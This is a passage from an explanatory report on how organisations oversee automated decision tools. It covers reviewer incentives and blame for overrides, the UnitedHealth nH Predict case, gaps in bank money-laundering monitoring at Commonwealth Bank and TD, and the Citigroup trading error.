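In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored the risk in each report from 1 to 20. The tool flagged the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one.

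The county later discovered a fault that had corrupted some of the tool's inputs, often by recording a zero where a family had a history. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores staff should have seen up to the end of 2017 and compared them with what staff had done.

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to make this distinction, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that band.

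Staff were less good at noticing when a score was too high. They rejected mistaken flags more often than correct ones, even though rejecting a flag needed a supervisor's approval. But they still investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had flagged as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all the reports it flagged as mandatory.

This is stronger evidence of what happens at work than an experiment with photographs, because the staff were experienced and the families were real. But the researchers studied the fault after the event and could not vary one condition at a time. They suggested several reasons for the result. Staff heard the original call and could open the county's records, which were still correct. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The tool also showed only a score, without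 an explanation that might have persuaded them to skip the records.

### Conditions for catching errors

Reviewers are most likely to catch an error if they have information that the tool lacks or has recorded wrongly. The hotline staff had the call and the family's records, and the fact-checkers could search the web. The electrician's bank statements would have given the credit officer the same advantage. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had only a short list of facts that the generic tool had already used, so they could reject its advice but had no way to tell when they should.

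Reviewers also have to be better than the tool at the cases they receive. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. People working without the AI were right about 80.6%, even when the researchers combined several people's answers by majority vote, so giving them the final say on every sentence would have made the results worse. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were right about 71.3% and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

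What reviewers see also affects whether they catch the tool's errors. When Jain and colleagues gave people the AI's search results and quoted evidence but not its verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This helped them when the AI was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong. A lender could apply this by showing the officer the tax return, the bank statements and any mismatch between them before revealing the score.

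These advantages can disappear as reviewers gain experience. In a later round, people from the same pool had become much better at checking facts, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing everything the AI produced, including its verdict and confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the hardest sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A better tool would also leave fewer cases where people can improve on its answers. A lender therefore has to repeat such tests when its staff or its tool changes.

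Pay can help only if extra effort leads to better decisions. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on online workers in which performance pay improved quality only in tasks where extra effort produced better work. The pay must also depend on the error in question, because a credit officer whose bonus depends on defaults has no financial reason to look for wrongly rejected applicants.

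## Setting reviewers' time, authority and blame for overrides

A credit officer with a well-founded doubt about a score may still follow it to avoid blame, even with no bonus at stake. An officer who approves the electrician's loan on the tool's advice can point to that advice if the electrician defaults, but one who rejects the loan against the advice has to explain alone why the bank lost a customer.

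### When a reviewer will override

Suppose the officer has read the file and puts the chance that the tool is wrong at p. The officer would receive blame L for a wrong override and sL for wrongly following the tool, where s is usually below 1 because people partly blame the tool. Overriding also takes effort c, such as writing a justification or finding a supervisor.

Expected cost of overriding = (1 − p) × L + c

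Expected cost of following = p × s × L

A self-interested officer overrides only if the first cost is lower, which means:

p > (1 + c/L) ÷ (1 + s)

The table applies this to several arrangements, with blame and effort in invented points.

| Arrangement | Blame for a wrong override | Blame for wrongly following | Effort of overriding | Officer overrides only if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
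| Equal blame, no effort | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| The tool gives cover | 100 | 20 | 0 | 83% |
| Cover, and overriding takes effort | 100 | 20 | 10 | 92% |
| The same, with less effort | 100 | 20 | 2 | 85% |
| The same, with less blame for overrides | 20 | 20 | 10 | 75% |
| Less effort and less blame for overrides | 20 | 20 | 2 | 55% |
| No blame for any mistake | 0 | 0 | 2 | Never overrides |

In the last row, nobody suffers for any mistake, so the officer always follows the tool because overriding it takes more effort. Forgiving wrong overrides therefore works only if officers still answer for errors they could have caught. Most reviewers are not purely selfish, and one who cares about customers will feel bad about letting an error through, which has the same effect as a higher s.

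The bank's best threshold for an override depends on whether the tool recommends approval or rejection. In the earlier example, a repaid loan earns $400 and a default costs $5,000. If the tool recommends approval, the bank gains from a rejection whenever the chance of default exceeds 400 ÷ 5,400, or 7%. If the tool recommends rejection, the bank gains from an approval only when the chance of repayment exceeds 5,000 ÷ 5,400, or 93%. An officer with a threshold of 92% for both would handle recommended rejections about as the bank wants, but would approve many loans that the bank should refuse.

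### Recommendations as cover

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a similar model of someone who chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as a judge who can jail or release a defendant. Jailing someone needlessly costs J, and releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court costs R. The judge also suffers an extra loss B for making either mistake against a recommendation. The judge then releases a defendant only if the risk is no higher than:

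J ÷ (J + R + B) after a recommendation to jail

(J + B) ÷ (J + R + B) after a recommendation to release

If all three losses are equal, the limit is 33% after the first recommendation and 67% after the second, compared with 50% without a recommendation. The judge can therefore make different decisions about two defendants whom they consider equally risky after taking the tool's information into account. This partly wastes information that the judge learned in the courtroom and the tool lacks.

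McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why people might feel this extra loss. One is institutional, since departing from a recommendation may trigger an audit or a public backlash. The other is psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may use the recommendation as the point from which they measure a loss. If the psychological explanation is right, a firm's promise not to punish wrong overrides will remove only part of the effect.

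McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing what the tool recommends. If people are afraid to override "jail", the tool should recommend jail less often. It could also give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, which withholds some information but leaves people free to use their own knowledge. The invented bank could show "approve" above 640, "reject" below 600 and nothing in between. This is a theoretical result, and they did not test it on real decisions.

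In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a case in which a government added recommendations to a tool without changing its predictions. From March 2011, court staff in Kentucky used a fixed checklist to score the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. They could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason in a few words, such as "flight risk".

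Across about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released on these lenient terms rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. This suggests that judges cared about more than the prediction, since otherwise the recommendation should have changed nothing.

The law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which accounted for part of this rise. Albright estimated that they had already done so in about 80% of cases. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, she compared defendants just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. After allowing for the cases in which judges had previously ignored the risk level, she found that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16%, or by 30 to 40%. Lenient decisions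 also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges had little need for a tool to identify these defendants as low risk.

Albright argues that a recommendation to release reduced the blame judges faced for one kind of mistake. Everyone can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. The recommendation lets the judge share the blame for the visible mistake with the legislature. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because Albright observed decisions, not blame. Some judges may have followed the recommendations out of respect for the legislature's wishes. The effort of overriding can explain little, since it took only a few words.

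Protecting reviewers from blame can sometimes improve their decisions. If judges had been jailing too many people because only wrongful releases were visible, the recommendation partly corrected that. A bank similarly notices wrong approvals more than wrong rejections, so a recommendation to approve can help an officer accept a good borrower with an unusual file. But the same recommendation also protects the officer from blame for approving the electrician's loan without reading the bank statements.

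Greater scrutiny does not necessarily make reviewers use a tool better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon after. Pretrial misconduct rates changed little.

There is also a good argument against encouraging overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. A bank that made overriding easier without giving officers better information might get more bad overrides.

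### The UnitedHealth case

A firm can also penalise staff for overriding a tool even when they are right. Press reports say this happened at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group that manages care after hospital stays. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, its tool, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient needs by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

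InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* describes internal documents reported on by the health news outlet STAT. They showed managers setting a goal for clinical staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Potter, a critic of health insurers, writes that this was a target for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as "a guide".

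A goal of 1% leaves very little room for judgement. If a care coordinator has 50 patients with projected stays averaging 20 days, the projected total is 1,000 days. If the goal applied to that total, the coordinator could add only ten days, and one patient who needed two more weeks would exceed the limit unless others left early. An insurer could defend the goal as a way to prevent needlessly long stays, but it restricts necessary days as well as unnecessary ones.

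In the override formula, a penalty of this kind works like extra effort because it applies to right and wrong overrides alike. Only ten more points of penalty would stop an officer with a threshold of 92% (the third row of the table) from overriding at all, because the officer would then gain nothing by correcting the tool, even when certain it was wrong.

Former patients with Medicare Advantage plans and their heirs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements. Under these plans, private insurers provide the cover of the federal health programme for older people. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at 91. Potter writes that the insurer covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second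 Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover the care he received after the denial, but denies any liability.

The widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. The complaint alleges that about 90% of denials were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so these figures can't be used to work out how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. If the appeal rate is right, though, staff who follow the tool when it is wrong will hardly ever hear about the mistake, which makes following the tool safer for them.

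In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the legal claims but let those for breach of contract and good faith continue, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. The court has to decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise.

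The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) postponed the question of whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage. It required the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how care coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. These may show whether the 1% goal existed and what happened to staff who missed it. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on the savings it expected from managing this care and on its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool.

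The order cites an October 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using the subsidiary and its tool at the same time, the increase alone doesn't show which of them caused it or whether the additional denials were wrong.

As of September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs represent other patients. The timetable set in May gives them until 31 December 2026 to request certification (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

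### Blaming the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person closest to an automated system who is blamed when it fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the system and the organisation behind it, as the front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. A credit officer is in this position if the bank allows one minute per file, shows only the form and the score, and then disciplines the officer when a borrower defaults.

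Elish also argues that people perform badly when they have to take over from a machine at the last moment. The EDPS cites this argument alongside a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on a phone and that Uber's system did too little to detect such distraction. The driver failed at the task, but Uber had relied on a person to stay alert while the car did nearly all the driving.

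The opposite worry is that when many people share the blame, nobody is responsible. Albright recalls a healthcare algorithm that researchers found to be racially biased in choosing patients for extra care. Its developer replied that doctors were meant to use the recommendation as only one of many pieces of information. If the doctors say they followed the recommendation, each side has an excuse. UnitedHealth's description of its tool as a guide raises the same problem, because it makes staff responsible even though the company may have told them to stay close to the tool's projections.

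A firm can reduce both dangers by deciding what each person answers for. The credit officer should answer for opening the bank statements and recording an honest reason. The team manager should answer for giving the officer enough time to read the statements, and the modelling team for telling officers about the scorecard's known weaknesses. The executive in charge of lending remains accountable for the whole process. An officer who had the statements and an hour to review them but never opened them is at fault, but if the officer had only a minute, the fault lies with the manager or whoever set the manager's staffing budget. The firm should write down these responsibilities before anything goes wrong, because after a loss the more powerful people have a strong interest in blaming the officer.

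### Designing the reviewer's job

Research on work design examines how people's tasks, responsibilities and relationships at work affect their motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to people who oversee AI. In four workshops, specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or to concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. The researchers turned these wishes into twelve design considerations but did not test them.

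Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months in their normal jobs. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on at least five a week. They found the work manageable but repetitive, and felt cut off from the students and from one another. In the last weeks, the researchers changed the software. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and tutors valued a feature for sharing cases with colleagues. The study describes how oversight felt to the tutors over time, but with eight people and no comparison group, it did not establish whether the changes helped them catch more errors.

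The evidence for particular measures is uneven:

| Measure | What researchers have tested | What is only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Enough minutes per case | Older experiments found that time pressure increased reliance on tools | The EDPS advises fitting the time to the decision, but nobody has established the right number of minutes for a loan file |
| Training on known errors | These studies did not test it | The EDPS recommends training in a tool's strengths and limits |
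| Override without a superior's consent | In Kentucky, judges could override in a few words, but recommendations still changed their decisions | The EDPS says reviewers need real power to override |
| No penalty for reasoned disagreement | Judges followed the tool more under public scrutiny, but nobody removed a penalty to see what happened | The EDPS says reviewers must not fear consequences for overriding |
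| Access to the evidence | In fact-checking, seeing the evidence without the AI's verdict improved accuracy, until reviewers gained experience | The EDPS wants tools to show how confident they are and why |
| Varied work and contact with colleagues | Eight tutors liked them | Faas and colleagues (2025) include them in their twelve considerations |

**Time.** A bank can give doubtful files more time than others. The lender with 1,000 applications a day sends 100 to its officers, who need about 33 hours to spend 20 minutes on each. In about the same time, they could spend an hour on each of the 15 most doubtful files and 13 minutes on each of the other 85. If an officer's hour costs $60, the longer check pays for itself if it prevents one $5,000 default in every 83 files. The bank would have to drop its target for files closed per day, or the longer checks would count against the officers who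 chose them.

A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that the company's system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second, according to Potter. Cigna is contesting the case. Nobody can review a medical file in a second, so recording the time spent on each case can show when no real review took place.

**Training.** General experience is not enough protection against a wrong recommendation. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, both experienced and inexperienced radiologists became significantly less accurate. A bank could train officers on past files with known outcomes, including some with inflated incomes or missing debts. Most of the files should be ones the tool got right, because officers who practise only on errors may learn to override too often, a danger the bail judges'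 record suggests is real.

**Authority.** From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups for different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear rules on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers' formal power was not enough when their managers wanted to avoid blame.

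Requiring a superior's consent adds effort and lets the superior block the override. The bank could let credit officers override alone and have someone outside the lending business read a sample of their reasons later. For unusually large loans, a second officer of equal rank could give an opinion. The bank could also ask for a short reason whether officers follow the tool or override it. If both choices take the same effort, c drops out of the formula. At two minutes a file, writing reasons would take the lender's officers about three hours a day in total, and some would soon paste in a standard sentence, so the bank might ask for reasons only on the more doubtful files.

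**Blame.** A manager who judges each override by its outcome will discourage good ones. Suppose an officer rejects ten loans that the tool recommended, each with a 30% chance of default. On average, seven of the borrowers would have repaid, so the tool would have been right about most of the loans. But the officer saves the bank $15,000 in total losses on the three defaults and gives up $2,800 in total profit on the other seven loans, a net gain of $12,200. The bank should therefore ask whether the officer's reason was sound given the evidence available at the time. An officer who cites a mismatch between the tax return and the application has a sound reason, even if the borrower would have repaid. One who cites only a bad feeling may need more training, and one who favours friends should still face discipline.

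Overrides can also attract more attention than other decisions. If a manager discusses every override at the weekly meeting but never mentions errors that officers let through, officers will notice, whatever the written policy says. Reviewing equal numbers of overrides and such errors would help. An officer's override rate alone is a poor measure of their work.

The tool's explanation is a poor substitute for the applicant's documents. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They were significantly less accurate when the tool gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. An explanation of the electrician's score might list "high income" as a strength, which would make the false income figure more convincing.

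**Feedback.** The tutors in the 2026 field study by Faas and colleagues never stopped wondering whether their feedback mattered, even after the software improved. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, so the tutors had little chance to see any effect. Faas and colleagues concluded that better software could not solve this problem, because reviewers need to see how their work changes the system and affects people. Professionals in the European Commission's experiment also asked to hear how their decisions turned out. Every month, a bank could tell each officer which of the loans they approved have fallen behind on payments, and what the modelling team has done about the faults the officer reported. If three officers report that one broker's customers all seem to earn $95,000, they should hear within weeks whether anyone has called the broker.

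## Funding automated monitoring and acting on its alerts

The officers' reports about the broker are useful only if someone has time to read them. Banks looking for money laundering have the same problem on a much larger scale, because software that checks millions of payments can raise alerts faster than staff can read them.

### From payment to report

Transaction monitoring means automatically checking customers' payments, deposits and withdrawals for signs of crime. Most of it relies on rules, such as flagging any business that deposits more than $50,000 in cash in a week, or any account that pays money out within a day of receiving it. A statistical model can instead score how unusual an account's activity is.

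When activity matches a rule, the system raises an alert. An analyst looks at the customer's history and either closes the alert or passes it to a senior colleague, who decides whether to report the activity to the authorities. Staff can also raise alerts by hand, for example when a customer brings a bag of cash to a branch. Commonwealth Bank's analysts reviewed about 234,000 alerts between 2012 and 2017 and filed more than 44,000 reports, roughly one for every five alerts, according to facts the bank agreed with AUSTRAC (Commonwealth Bank of Australia, *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval*, 2018). Banks must also report every large cash transaction, suspicious or not, and software can do this without an analyst.

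Monitoring can fail because the software never checked a transaction, because nobody read the alert, or because the warning was too easy to dismiss. Hiring analysts helps only when alerts go unread.

### Why monitoring lacks money

A bank sees the cost of monitoring every year in salaries and software. The benefits go mostly to others, such as people who would have been victims of crimes that the police prevent. The bank itself benefits largely by avoiding fines.

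Suppose a bank can save $10 million a year by leaving its monitoring out of date, but doing so creates a 3% chance each year of a $1 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $30 million a year, which is more than the bank saves. But an executive who stays for four years has an 89% chance (0.97 to the power of 4) of leaving before any penalty, and will have met the budget every year.

Commonwealth Bank's procedure for choosing large investments had a similar bias. Laker and colleagues found that finance staff asked of proposed projects, "Any fines levied historically?" The bank approved risk-reduction projects only if the harm was both likely and serious. Executives knew what each project would cost, but when they rejected or postponed one, nobody assessed the risk of going without it.

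More money would not have been enough. In 2014/15 the bank raised its funding for large projects from about A$850 million to A$1.2 billion, then cut it the next year because it could not carry out so many at once.

### Three ways to deal with a backlog

Suppose a bank's software raises 10,000 alerts a month and each takes half an hour to review. The bank has 25 analysts with 140 working hours a month each:

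Work arriving = 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 hours

Work the team can do = 25 × 140 = 3,500 hours, or 7,000 alerts

If a monitoring system produces 10,000 alerts a month and analysts can review 7,000, the backlog grows by 3,000 a month. After a year, 36,000 alerts are waiting and a new one takes about five months to reach an analyst, by which time the money has probably gone. If 500 of each month's alerts warrant a report, analysts who work in order of arrival find only 350 such alerts a month.

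| | Raise the threshold | Hire analysts | Improve the rules or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Drop the 3,000 alerts with the smallest sums, 60 of which deserve a report | Add 11 analysts | Raise 7,000 better-chosen alerts that still include all 500 |
| Reportable cases found each month | 440 | 500 | 500, once the new system works |
| Cost | Almost nothing | About $1 million a year | $2 million and 18 months' work |
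| Who gains | The manager who answers for the budget, and criminals who keep their payments small | The police, and analysts under less pressure | The police, analysts and whoever runs the department in two years |

A bank that cannot read every alert does better to raise the threshold and drop the least suspicious ones than to let all of them wait. But the 60 cases lost each month would not appear in management reports, as an embarrassing backlog of 36,000 alerts does. To find them, the bank has to review a sample of activity just below the threshold. Reviewing 300 cases takes 150 hours and would turn up about six that deserve a report. Someone not responsible for the monitoring budget should see that result before the threshold changes.

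Hiring 11 analysts stops the backlog from growing but hardly reduces it. Clearing 36,000 old alerts within a year would take about 11 more analysts. Banks under orders from a regulator often hire contractors to clear a backlog and let them go once the queue is short, according to American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles*. The backlog then returns if the permanent team is still too small.

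Better rules cost money now, but most of the financial benefit comes in later budgets, so a manager who has to find savings this year will be tempted to postpone the rules first.

### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank introduced machines that counted cash and credited it to an account at once. People could deposit money anonymously, at any hour and without limit, and then send it abroad immediately. The bank began with five machines. By May 2017 it had 805, which accepted about A$1.7 billion in cash that month.

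Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more within ten business days. Commonwealth Bank's software found reportable deposits by searching for two transaction codes. In November 2012 the bank introduced a third code, 5000, to get rid of an error message in its online banking service. Nobody added the new code to the search, so for nearly three years the software filed no reports on deposits that carried it.

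The bank had tested the reporting process when it launched the machines, but it did not notice this later fault. In August 2015 AUSTRAC could not find cash reports for two deposits that the bank had mentioned in another report, so it asked the bank about them. The bank then discovered that it had failed to report 53,506 deposits worth A$624.7 million on time. About A$17.5 million of this was linked to money-laundering syndicates that police were investigating or prosecuting, or to connected accounts.

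The late reports made up about 95% of those due from the machines but only 2.3% of all the large-cash reports the bank filed in that period, so anyone watching the total could easily have missed the gap. In an average month, the machines took about 1,650 large deposits and the software reported about 80 of them on time. Comparing those two counts each month for the machines alone would have exposed the gap. The count of deposits should come from the machines' own cash records, because a count based on the same two codes would have missed the same deposits.

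A second fault affected the software that looked for suspicious activity. In October 2012 the bank merged data from two systems and left the account type blank for 778,370 accounts. Many rules depended on whether an account was personal or commercial, so they did not work as intended on these accounts. The bank found the error in June 2014 and corrected the code by September, but did not restore full monitoring until October 2015. After any change to its data, a bank can run invented suspicious transactions through a test copy of the system and check that each one raises an alert.

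Even when the software raised alerts, analysts sometimes did not review them for months. The bank still relied on monitoring as a reason not to restrict the machines. In July 2016 it rated their remaining risk as low because its monitoring was producing reports of suspicious deposits. It began imposing daily deposit limits only in November 2017, after AUSTRAC sued. Such limits work without anyone reading an alert, though they inconvenience shops and other honest businesses that handle a lot of cash.

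In June 2018 the bank agreed to pay a penalty of A$700 million, subject to the court's approval. This included A$125 million for the late cash reports and A$100 million for the unmonitored accounts, according to Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case*. AUSTRAC and the bank agreed that none of the breaches was deliberate.

### Audit findings that stayed open

Internal auditors had warned Commonwealth Bank about its money-laundering controls well before the lawsuit. They issued reports with their most serious rating, "Red", in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In the second report, they noted that an issue from the first had not progressed because nobody was responsible for the process. They also checked five money-laundering issues in December 2014 and found that staff had closed four without fully dealing with the risk.

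Laker and colleagues found that members of the board's audit committee generally read summaries of Red reports rather than the reports themselves. The committee did not routinely question the managers responsible for the problems, and it received no regular figures on missed deadlines. At comparable banks, the responsible managers explained the findings to the audit committee in person and often needed its approval to extend a deadline.

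Audit findings can pile up just as alerts do. Commonwealth Bank urged its staff to speak up, and the number of issues they identified rose by 24% in 2016, but the bank did not improve as much at fixing them. Over the three years to mid-2017, the time taken to resolve a serious issue rose from 200 to 275 days. Managers also closed some issues too soon. Auditors found that 12% of the audit issues that business units closed in the first half of 2016 still carried some of the original risk.

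Action on a known problem often began only when an auditor, a regulator or the press took an interest. One project to fix weak controls started after APRA demanded it. The project ended in January 2015, although auditors saw too little evidence that the problems had been solved, and resumed after a Red report that October.

A bank can reduce premature closure by letting only the person who raised an issue close it, and only after testing the repair. It can also require the responsible executive to explain any second deadline extension to the audit committee. Both rules take up auditors' and directors' time, so they should apply only to serious issues.

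### TD Bank's flat budget

Unlike Commonwealth Bank, which overlooked a code, TD Bank knew about many of the gaps in its monitoring and left them open. TD, the tenth-largest bank in the United States and part of a Canadian group, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate cash reports and fail to maintain adequate controls. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* sets out what the bank admitted about its conduct from 2014 to 2023.

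Senior executives expected every department's budget to stay level from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose about 26%. In their self-assessments, the two executives in charge of that work praised their own ability to stay within the flat budget.

For more than a decade, TD did not monitor domestic electronic transfers, most cheques or transfers between accounts at the bank. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its software did not check 92% of transactions, which were worth $18.3 trillion. Some of these carried little risk, but the bank had never systematically reviewed which ones. Employees proposed monitoring electronic transfers in 2012, 2019 and 2020, but the bank did not adopt their proposals.

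TD added no monitoring rules between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. For payments involving high-risk countries, executives approved new thresholds only if they would not increase the number of false alarms. TD told its supervisor that it monitored Zelle, a service for payments between individuals. The two rules it used flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. But the bank capped customers' Zelle payments at $10,000 in 30 days, so the rules could hardly ever raise an alert.

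In 2011 TD switched off its rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them, and did not restore them until late 2022. During that time one criminal network put more than $122 million in cash into a single account without triggering an automatic alert. One of the missing rules would have raised about 161 alerts on that account and 271 on another network's accounts. At half an hour per alert, reviewing all 432 would have taken an analyst 216 hours. The rule would also have flagged honest businesses, so reviewing all of its alerts would have taken longer. Testing could have shown how much longer, but between 2018 and 2022 TD tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

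Branch staff noticed some of what the software missed. Between 2018 and 2021, Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank, much of it by depositing cash in accounts held in other people's names. When one employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Sze gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

Some employees did report the deposits internally, but the team that read their reports was understaffed. In August 2020 a manager let the team tell branches to stop sending reports on certain customers unless the customers' behaviour changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several employees concluded that the bank accepted what these customers were doing. A senior compliance executive also received regular reports in 2020 that flagged unusual activity by companies in the network. The executive was the only recipient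 but assumed that others received the reports too, and so did not read them carefully.

Acting on a warning also takes staff. For much of the period, TD had one employee to handle thousands of account-closure requests a year. Customers moved another $5.16 billion through accounts the bank had already decided to close.

TD agreed to pay American authorities a total of $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). The US Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, found that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. The admitted facts are strong evidence about the bank, but they come from a plea agreement, which includes little of any defence its executives might offer.

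A bank can avoid TD's main mistake by basing its monitoring budget on the workload instead of last year's spending. In the earlier example, 10,000 alerts at half an hour each require 36 analysts. If the bank pays for only 25, an executive should sign a statement of which alerts will wait and for how long. The board should also receive a yearly list of the transaction types the software does not check, with a reason for each.

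The bank needs a named person responsible for each unread alert and a limit on how long it can stay unread. If any alert is still unread after 30 days, the head of compliance could automatically gain authority to hire temporary staff. The age of the oldest unread alert is a more useful measure here than the number closed, because analysts can raise that number by taking the easy cases first or by barely reading the alerts.

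### The Citigroup trade

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered this figure as the number of units instead of their value, creating an order worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next.

A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Reading the whole list at two seconds per warning would have taken about 24 minutes. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. A second window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

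Automatic controls prevented a much larger loss:

| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Limits the trader could not override | Stopped $248 billion, leaving $196 billion |
| Controls in the trading system | Blocked seven more orders, leaving $189 billion |
| A program that spread the sales over the day | Sent only small parts of each order to the market at a time |
| Four controls during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
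| The trader, 14 minutes after placing the order | Cancelled the rest |

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. A leading European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33.9 million.

Other staff had a chance to catch the mistake. Eight minutes before the order, the team that normally watched the firm's own trades had handed that work to another desk because staff were on leave. That desk mainly watched clients' trades and escalated none of the 284 alerts that the order produced. A separate risk team saw only eight of the alerts because its system filtered out the rest. It emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

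The trader made a careless mistake, but the design of the warnings made it easy to miss. If a trader places 5,000 orders a year, each order triggers a pop-up, and only one order is wrong, dismissing the pop-up is correct 4,999 times. People learn to ignore warnings like these, as they learned to ignore breached risk limits at JPMorgan. Asking traders to read warnings more carefully would probably not change this for long.

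A better warning would have shown only the line "This order is more than 7,000 times the size you intended." To produce it, the system could have the trader type the intended value a second time and compare the two figures. Minor warnings should appear elsewhere, or not at all. The system should block any order far outside the normal range until a second person who has no part in the trade approves it.

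Citigroup had used such a control in New York since 2013, limiting the total value of a set of orders. The London desk had no equivalent, and the FCA considered its $2 billion limit on each individual order too high. The firm had also loosened another important control when markets became volatile early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and had not reviewed whether the new setting was still effective. A temporary change to a limit should therefore have an end date, after which the old limit returns unless someone justifies keeping the new one.

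Under strict limits, a genuine order may get a worse price while it waits for approval. If a desk's largest genuine order in the past year was $2 billion, a $5 billion limit on the total would rarely delay a genuine order and would have stopped all $444 billion.

### Using AI to sort alerts

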